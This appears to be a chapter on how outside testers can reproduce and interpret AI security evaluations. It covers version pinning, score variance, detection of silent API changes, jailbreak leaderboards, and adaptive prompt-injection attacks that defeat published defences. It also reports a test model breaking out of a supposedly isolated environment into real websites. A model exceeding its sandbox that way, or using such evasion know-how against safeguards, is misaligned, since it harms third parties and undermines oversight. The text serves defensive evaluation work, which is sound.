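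Reruns take time and computing power, so few cover every test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors might repeat a whole set of tests when the risks are high and they have the resources. More often, they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

### Three ways to repeat a result

An outsider can recompute a score from saved outputs, rerun the same test, or check the same claim with a different method.

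| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Raw outputs and scoring rules | Arithmetic errors, scoring errors, dropped items | A lucky run, a misconfigured system |
| Rerun the test | The pinned version and the full test | Luck, selection, undocumented settings | Flaws in the test itself |
| Use another method | Access to the same system | Weak attacks, unsuitable tasks | Whether the first score was accurate |

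The maker of TernMail, the imaginary email assistant, reported that 24 of 1,200 attacks (2.0%) succeeded. With the saved transcripts, an outsider could recount the successes and read all 1,176 apparent failures instead of a sample of 200. The outsider would have to run the attacks again to learn whether 2.0% was a lucky result, and write new ones to learn whether the contractor's attacks were any good.

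Recomputing results from saved data takes the least work of any check, and it's still possible after the model is gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a research team's audit of its own study, reports that 10 of the study's 15 models had disappeared by August 17, about two months after the team finished its measurements. The team could still redo several analyses because it had kept 293 raw outputs. If it had kept only summary files, nobody could have checked half of the paper.

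The Forum treats reruns as a form of confirmation, which examines the developer's own tests. Confirmation also includes reviews of the method and the reasoning, which don't require a new run. In the Forum's other main category, robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. "Robustness" here means whether a conclusion holds up under another method, not a robustness score. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one may need both.

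A test that uses a different method can't replace an exact rerun, because two methods can give different results even when nobody has done anything wrong. That is why METR's and Anthropic's RE-Bench scores for the same model were so hard to compare. If METR had first repeated Anthropic's test exactly, the difference between the scores would have been much easier to explain.

### What to pin

The tester should first specify the model snapshot. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in security research on language models, recommends reporting the exact endpoint version, commit ID or access date. For a downloadable model, the tester should also report the quantization level, or how coarsely the weights were rounded to save memory.

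Reproducing a test also requires the same reasoning setting and system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message). An outsider who connects to a model directly may not get the system prompt used in the finished product. The prompt can also change unexpectedly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified system prompts went live three times in 2025 in the version of Grok on the social network X, twice because of rogue employees and once because of a bad update.

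The tester should record which safeguard filters and monitors were on, their versions, and what the system does with a blocked request. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, can send such a request to an older model.

The harness includes limits that are easy to overlook. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Gemini model whose reasoning counted towards its output limit and silently used up the space for the answer unless the tester switched reasoning off. Testers need to take the same care with the tool environment, including the versions of the simulated websites and mail servers and whether the agent can reach the internet. The benchmark release also matters, because a benchmark such as EVMbench can differ in size between versions.

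If a language model does the scoring, the tester has to fix the version of that model as well, and even then its judgments may vary. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a scorer model 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then repeated the same requests the next day. The ranking changed in 22 cases, although the service returned identical version information. A simple verdict of success or failure should be more stable, because a full ranking is unusually fragile and the scorer's first choice stayed the same 95% of the time. Zhu and Zhang suggest combining several judgments. In their simulation, combining five rankings raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%. An outsider can also check whether the scorer has changed by having it grade the developer's saved outputs again.

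The tester should record the date of every run. Some parts of a hosted system can't be held fixed, but a date at least lets readers compare the result with changes they learn about later.

### How close the scores should be

Two runs of the same test rarely give identical scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent set-ups on SWE-bench Verified. A set-up's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Standard deviations stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended in completely different solutions.

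Rankings can be steadier than scores. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, scores varied across three rounds with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the top two agents and the last one kept the same ranks in every round.

The total score can also stay nearly the same across runs while results on individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one model on a test of coding agents. The total score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. An outside tester should therefore compare results on each item as well as the total.

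If single runs have a standard deviation of s, and the developer and the outsider average k_A and k_B runs, then chance alone will keep their scores within this distance of each other 95% of the time:

1.96 × s × √(1/k_A + 1/k_B)

With s = 1.5 points and one run each, the distance is 4.2 points. With five runs each, it falls to 1.9.

For TernMail, the standard error on the same scenarios was 0.34 percentage points. If an outsider's rerun is equally precise, any result between about 1.0% and 3.0% is compatible with the company's 2.0%. If the outsider writes new scenarios of the same kind, the range widens to 0–4.1%, because the choice of scenarios adds variation.

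Compatible results don't prove agreement, though, since a small, noisy rerun is compatible with almost anything. Zhu and Zhang recommend an equivalence band, a range of differences that both sides agree in advance to treat as unimportant. The rerun succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the band. Suppose the band for TernMail is one point either way and the outsider gets 2.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.65 to 1.25 points, so the rerun hasn't shown agreement. If both sides had made 30 attempts per scenario instead of ten, the interval would have been about −0.25 to 0.85, and the rerun would have succeeded.

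How wide the band should be depends on the decision. TernMail's maker had set a limit of 5%, so a one-point difference would not have changed its decision to release, but it would have if the company had measured 4.5%.

### Why hosted models are hard to pin

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers or those of cloud companies, so an outsider has to trust that a name always refers to the same system. Developers intend some names to refer to different versions over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer snapshot on November 24, 2026, and will keep updating the snapshot. In May, OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name.

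Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model ID refers to a single fixed snapshot. Some older models also have short names that point to the most recent dated snapshot.

A fixed snapshot is not enough to make a robustness score reproducible. Anthropic keeps a model's weights the same but may change the systems around it, including the safety classifiers, the filters an attacker often has to get past. Opus 4.8's browser score with safeguards changed between two system cards, probably because of stronger protections. An outsider who tried to reproduce the first score after that change would have failed, even if Anthropic had measured it perfectly.

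Freezing the public service's safeguards would make tests easier to repeat, but it would leave customers exposed to attacks the developer already knows how to stop. The developer could instead update the public service and keep a frozen copy for outside testers for a few months.

Developers also retire hosted models. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard interface once the model reaches its shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists that date as December 11, 2026 for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. GPT-5 is one of the eight models in Epoch AI's comparison of published scores, so outsiders will soon be unable to rerun the comparison in full.

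Model retirement is only one of several obstacles to reproducing a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) began with 69 articles that had used OpenAI's services, and the researchers partly reproduced only two. Model retirement was the only obstacle specific to language models, and the others could have affected any kind of study.

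Testers who get access before release may not be testing the version that customers receive. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed only six hours to develop an attack that defeated the model's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented the institute from checking the final version. The test therefore didn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the weakness. After an early test, outside testers should repeat at least a sample of it on the released version.

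### Detecting silent changes and substitutions

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that the provider has not announced. Before a language model produces a word or part of a word (a token), it assigns a probability to each possible token, and some services reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and record these numbers for the first token of its answer. They compare two periods by calculating

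S = (1/m) × Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here m is the number of different tokens that appeared, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers look for values of S far above the usual level. The method can detect a single step of additional training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

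The team monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so there would be about a 7% chance of a change on a given endpoint during a month-long test. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes. They are known to have asked four providers, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

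*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects changes to a model using only its answers. Most providers don't reveal log probabilities: only about 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, do so. The test looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. The team tried it on 131 endpoints. They also cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025, although at their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

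Other tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. *KBF* (2026) describes one that asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ most. Of 28 endpoints run by resellers, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a test based on a model's text can wrongly flag an honest provider, and proposes instead comparing which tools the model chooses. An outside tester can avoid most of this risk by getting access directly from the developer.

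Version labels are a poor substitute for such tests. Some services return a "fingerprint" meant to identify the system behind an answer. Zhu and Zhang received 19 different fingerprints from OpenAI in one day, and answers with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but its repeated rankings matched only 88% of the time.

These methods are better at detecting a change in the model than a change in its safeguards. A new filter that blocks only harmful requests probably wouldn't change the answer to "x". To detect the filter, a tester would have to repeat a few of the attacks from the test at intervals and watch for a sudden change in the results.

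### Downloadable models

An outsider who downloads a model's weights can keep them forever. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a downloaded version is fixed by definition, whereas research on a closed model can no longer be replicated once the company retires the model.

Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, the tester has to run the downloaded copy, because a company hosting the same model can change it without notice. Of the 37 unannounced changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected, 34 affected models with downloadable weights.

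Even a downloaded model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Servers process several requests together, and the number in each group can slightly alter the arithmetic. Zhu and Zhang ran a scorer model on their own server with software designed to prevent this. When the server was otherwise idle, repeated rankings matched 98.7% of the time, leaving out malformed replies. When other requests were running, the figure fell to 89.3%, close to the 74–88% they measured on commercial services. Testers should also record the hardware, the software and how busy the server was.

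Downloading a model's weights fixes the version of the model being tested, but not any filters a company may add when it offers that model as a product. Those filters would need a separate test.

### The record each run should leave

Testers sometimes discover a fault months after a test and then need to know which results it affected. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a test with Irregular, an outside evaluator. The environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and the model broke into a real website with the same address as a made-up target. Irregular later traced its clients' public incidents to the same fault in a single scenario.

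A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that every run should leave a dated record, so that an evaluator can work out which clients' tests used a faulty configuration. The record below, for an imaginary outside rerun of the TernMail test, includes most of what the commentary asks for, plus the prompt, scorer and raw outputs, which a second tester would need. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

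| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and date | Rerun 2 of 3, December 1, 2026, 09:10–14:35 UTC |
| Model | TernMail 2.3, build of October 9. The service returned this build number with every answer. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and incoming filter, version 7, both on |
| Settings and prompt | Default reasoning, at most 40 steps, hash of the system prompt |
| Harness | Version 5.2, with its hash |
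| Environment | Mail server image 3. No internet access: a trial connection failed before the run. |
| Test | Release 1.4, all 124 scenarios, ten attempts each |
| Scorer | Checking software, version 2, and two human reviewers |
| Shared equipment | Same server image as tests for two other clients |
| Evidence | 1,240 transcripts, with their hashes, stored until December 2028 |

If the evaluator later finds a fault in mail server image 3, it can identify this run within minutes and withdraw or repeat only the results that depend on that image. The trial connection matters because an environment said to be isolated may not be, as in OpenAI's case.

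The commentary also recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify every client whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was discovered during someone else's test. Many contracts cover only incidents in the client's own test.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares how well four companies' models resist misuse. The researchers ran 1,500 fixed attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known components, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field and took it further only if it worked on at least half. They counted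 an attack as "universal" if it eventually worked on at least 75% of a field's requests.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, while the other two are statistical lower bounds. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. An attacker would then need to try more than 333 attacks on average to find one that works, which the researchers estimate would cost over $14,200.

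The size of the gap depends on how the attacker works. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who skips the cheap first round and tests every attack in full. The cost of attacking Gemini then rises to between $1,900 and $6,200 in the four fields where the random search succeeded. This makes the lower bound for the two strongest models only about two to seven times Gemini's cost, but the order of the models stays the same.

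Scoring errors probably affected the counts too. The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini as the scorer and compared its scores with human judgments of 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the scorer missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67%. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal attack in biology against any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, because expert attacks did pass the biology test against the older Grok 4.3. They may have passed because the scorer misses fewer successes when an attack is strong.

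The test conditions differed between models in several ways, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes them as identical. The researchers tested Gemini in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13. They limited Gemini to much shorter answers, though this may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses. In the first round, they ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to attack, so this difference worked against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best. None of these differences is likely to have changed the ranking.

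The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field. The full report supports a weaker claim, because it counts an attack that is universal in at least one field, and no random attack was universal in biology.

FAR.AI only partly pinned the versions it tested. Its report gives model names, test weeks, reasoning levels and output limits, but it doesn't identify the models by dated snapshot. Under Anthropic's policy, a Claude model's name is enough to identify its weights. But FAR.AI tested all the models through the companies' live services, where safeguards can change at any time. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask FAR.AI for the unredacted report, which should help them repeat the test. But if they got a different result, they might not be able to tell whether FAR.AI had made a mistake or the company had improved its filters.

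FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test leaves out attackers who revise their attacks after seeing the model's responses, and the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In the Forum's terms, this is a robustness assessment, because FAR.AI used its own method. It is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easier to misuse in July than the other two models, but it doesn't confirm or refute any score that the developers published.

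### NIST's blind-data programme

Rerunning a public test can't correct for a model that has already seen the answers. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that keeps the test data secret. Organizations submit unpublished data with a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment, scores them all the same way, and publishes the results with their uncertainty.

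The programme is still small and doesn't yet cover security. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually hopes to offer hundreds of tests. The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST's *FAQs* caution that a model may perform differently on new data and tasks.

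If the programme adds a security test, NIST or the data's owner will need independent experts to check the secret test items for errors. NIST plans to identify models by name in its results. For a security test, it should also state which snapshot and safeguard configuration were tested, so that readers know which version the score applies to.

### A minimum checklist

An outside tester who wants others to be able to rely on a rerun should do at least the following:

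1. Write down the claim under test, and whether the work will recompute the score, rerun the test or use another method.
2. Get the exact version of every component. For anything the developer hosts, ask for written confirmation of the version and of whether customers receive the same one.
3. Agree with the developer on the number of runs, the grounds for excluding items and the equivalence band before the first run.
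4. Rescore a sample of the developer's saved outputs, to check that both sides' scorers give the same verdicts.
5. Send the same small set of harmless and harmful requests at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. If the responses change by more than the usual variation, find out why before continuing.
6. Report every completed run, including any that the tester later repeated because of a fault.
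7. Publish the difference between the two scores with its error range, and list anything that the tester could not pin.
8. Keep the run records and raw outputs for as long as anyone is likely to rely on the score, in secure storage if they contain hazardous material.
9. If the test took place before release, repeat a sample of it on the version that customers receive.

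## The case that no fixed test shows a system is secure

An outside tester can reproduce a developer's score exactly while customers remain exposed, because both may have used the same weak attacks. Many security researchers therefore care less about who runs a test than about who plays the attacker. A system is secure only if it withstands every attack that someone might realistically try, so even after a thousand attacks fail, the next could show that it isn't secure.

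Tests of knowledge don't have this problem to the same degree. A model that answers 85% of one set of science questions correctly will probably do about as well on another set of the same kind, since nobody picks the questions to catch it out. An attacker does exactly that. If p(a) is the probability that attack a succeeds, a fixed test estimates

the average of p(a) over the attacks in the test

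but someone who searches for attacks and reuses the best one can reach

the maximum of p(a) over the attacks they can find

The average success rate across all attacks can be far lower than the success rate of the best one. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible attacks works, and that it works 80% of the time. The average success rate is then 0.008%, but an attacker who finds a working attack will succeed 80% of the time. A test of 72 randomly chosen attacks has a 99.3% chance of including none that work.

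### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's safety rules). The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs, or run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

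One of the largest reversals involved MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but software that revised its attacks after each try raised the rate to 96%. The higher figure comes from a subset of AgentDojo's scenarios. The change in test conditions explains little of the gap, because a fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' own test.

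The table shows their AgentDojo results for two ordinary models, alone and with seven defences. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario. The last column counts only the scenarios where the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Median tries to first success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
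| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 20 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A buyer who saw only those eight attack success rates of 0% could not have known that an adaptive attacker could succeed in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

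Human attackers did better still. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the results with the software's on 29 scenarios. The software succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in each. Part of the human advantage was that hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the software had only one run at it. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. Most individual submissions failed. With MELON on, at most 2.4% of them worked, whichever model it was protecting.

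The attackers in this study had advantages that a real one might lack. For example, the attacking software could see how confident each filter was that it had detected an attack. The rates also can't be used to rank all 12 defences, because the team followed each original paper's own test procedure. But the study still shows that the published near-zero rates understated what a determined attacker could do, and showing this did not require a realistic average attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing "cannot prove that a defense is robust". They think a tester should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and can at most report having failed.

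*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap, though a smaller one. It tested seven defences on two small open models and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, this rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 points higher with adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong against fixed ones.

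Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, which they had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable there. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases.

Work by He and colleagues also gives some grounds for optimism. They trained their own defence to check each action against the user's original request, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. The worst result on Qwen3-4B was three successes in 40 cases, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 20%. This result also comes from the defence's inventors, as did most of the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

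### The test of Claude Code's auto mode

A commissioned test from the summer of 2026 shows how much a careful fixed test can leave out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which software checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, reports several tests of auto mode, including one for prompt injection that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester.

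Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code version 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex version 0.144.5. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83% succeeded.

The test had named versions, held-out scenarios, repeated runs and an outside tester, which is more than most published scores have. It also had limits, most of which Anthropic disclosed. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not on any of the systems in the results, so for those systems this was a fixed test. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not cover the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than the full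 protections a customer might have.

The test also showed little about auto mode itself, because almost every attack failed without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were harder than ordinary use, so customers should not expect a 7% miss rate. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89% of a set of clearly dangerous commands, while human reviewers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

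The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 60 to 80% of the time in samples of five.

### What zero successes can rule out

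How high could the true success rate be if 720 attempts all fail? If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, this gives about 0.4% (3/n is a close approximation). But repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. In the extreme case, the nine repeats of each scenario add no information and the test has only 72 independent results, which raises the bound to about 4%.

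The truth probably lies in between. If attempts on the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, then n attempts, with m per scenario, are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In the TernMail example, ρ was about 0.28.

| Assumption about the ten runs | Independent results | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 720 | 0.4% |
| Correlated as in the TernMail example | About 200 | 1.5% |
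| Always the same outcome | 72 | 4% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because the results don't vary. A cautious reader should therefore use the 4% bound. More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't lower the bound, and reducing it to 0.5% would take about 600 scenarios.

Both bounds hold only for attacks that could have been drawn from the same pool as the 72 in the test. Trajectory Labs drew that pool from indirect prompt injections tuned on Opus 4.7. An attacker can use other kinds of attack, which neither bound covers.

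That is why Anthropic's result and Rehberger's can both be correct. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first discussed Rehberger's attack as a prompt injection. He added a correction three days later, after a reader pointed out that the model never followed an attacker's instructions, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. Even a far larger sample of prompt injections would not have included it. The percentages also measure different things, since Anthropic's zero is an average over many prewritten attacks, while Rehberger's 60 to 80% is the success rate of one attack he already knew could work.

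Five runs is a tiny sample, but it is enough for Rehberger to show that a weakness exists. If an attack succeeds in three of five independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 19%. However, no amount of data from a fixed set of attacks can show that a system has no weaknesses.

Willison and Rehberger recommend running coding agents in an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. This limits the damage from a successful attack, including one that no tester has thought of.

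### BIML's objection to security ratings

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group, argues that no benchmark score should serve as a security rating. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when many people treated penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, as a measure of how secure the system was. In the paper's press release (BIML, 2026), co-author Gary McGraw calls such a test a "badness-ometer" that tops out at "who knows?", meaning that it can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

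BIML also objects that security is a property of a whole system, not of one component. A model's score can't reflect which passwords and tools a company gives its agent or who checks the agent's work, so two companies could use the same model and face very different risks.

BIML calls benchmarks "fundamentally broken" and says they fail even at measuring capabilities, but it would still use them to compare models on specific tasks. These positions are compatible because a comparison only needs to put the models in the right order, while a rating also needs the level to be right. If the attacks are too easy for every model, all the scores will overstate security, but the order may still be right. Contamination and faulty scorers can distort comparisons too.

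BIML recommends looking at how developers build their systems instead of relying on a rating. Over 30 years, software companies moved from testing finished products to examining code and design, and then to standards for the development process. BIML wants AI developers to control where their training data comes from, study what happens inside their models, and find out which checks reliably reduce risk. The last of these is the proposal's weak point, because until someone finds out which checks work, a buyer has no more reason to trust a record of good process than a good score.

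Some system designs offer stronger assurance than either. An agent can plan all its actions before it reads any outside material, so that instructions hidden in the material can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because the attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. But these agents can do fewer kinds of work, since many tasks require the agent to decide what to do next based on what it has just read.

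### What fixed tests do well

Fixed tests remain useful for questions narrower than whether a system is secure. OpenAI described its own use of them in a December 3 post. RBC-Ukraine's news report on the post, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), lists three purposes: comparing model generations, detecting regressions and checking whether fixes work.

The auto mode test is better evidence for a comparison than for the security of any one product, because every system faced the same attacks. The reported 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to 42 successful attacks in 720 attempts. With OpenAI's checks on actions switched off, the rate was 19.03%, or 137 successes. The difference from the Claude models is clearly too large to be chance with the checks off, but less certain with them on. Each scenario was run ten times, so the 42 successes must come from at least five scenarios,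 but Anthropic doesn't give the actual number. If it was exactly five, a comparison by scenario would give p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. OpenAI had also released a new version of its checks by the time Anthropic published.

A ranking from a fixed test may not hold for other attacks. In He and colleagues' study, the filter PIGuard had the lowest average attack success rate of the seven existing defences against fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, at 3.3%. Against adaptive attacks it had the highest, at 33.8%, slightly above the 32.1% with no defence. The same reversal occurred on Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer choosing among these defences by the fixed test would have picked the one that did worst against adaptive attacks. The ranking on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which also uses fixed attacks, might also change under other attacks, although its gaps between models were much wider.

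Regression checks depend less on how well the attacks represent real-world attacks. A developer that runs the same attacks before and after an update can see whether any that used to fail now succeed. If the update raises the success rate from 1% to 6%, the developer has reason to investigate, whatever the rate on new attacks.

A fixed test can also set a minimum bar. Anyone can try a published attack, so a system that fails against one isn't ready for release, and no adaptive test is needed to show that. A fixed attack takes one run per scenario, while Nasr and colleagues' software could use 800, so it makes sense to run adaptive tests only on systems that have passed the fixed one.

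Finally, adaptive tests don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. In OpenAI's adversarial audits, AI agents search for bad behaviour. According to RBC-Ukraine, the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how common a problem is in real use. Most attackers are also less persistent than the ones Nasr and colleagues simulated. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. A company that mainly wants to know how many unsophisticated attacks will get through may learn more from a large, up-to-date set of fixed attacks.

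### Repeating an adaptive test

Adaptive testing conflicts with the demand that an outsider be able to repeat a test exactly. Because a model's responses vary, two searches that start identically soon diverge. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs of their own software. Tests with human attackers are even harder to repeat, because attackers differ in skill and remember what worked last time. If the developer has fixed the weaknesses the first group found, the second group will face a different system.

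A fixed attack budget eases this conflict. The tester specifies the attacker's resources instead of the attacks: how many tries, how much time and computing power, which responses the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows about the defences. A second tester can then follow the same procedure on the same pinned version. The attacks will differ, but the success rates should be similar, and several runs will show how much they vary.

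Anthropic already fixes the number of tries in some of its tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attackers had 200 attempts per coding scenario and succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. But the number of tries is only one part of the attacker's budget. Anthropic has elsewhere reported 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in a coding test, presumably with different attackers, scenarios or safeguards.

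The attacker's knowledge can matter as much. On one model, Nasr and colleagues' software beat the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when it wasn't told how the defence worked, and in 95% when it had full details. A developer could truthfully report the lower figure, but it would be a poor guide to security once the details became public. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, and testers should state when they assume the attacker knows less.

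A tester can also report how often attacks succeed at several budgets, such as 10, 50, 200 and 800 tries. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 tries. Their median figures show that PIGuard added some effort, raising the number of tries needed against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, but software can make 46 tries very quickly.

Some protections have improved a lot when measured by how long experts need to get past them, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reported that the institute's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

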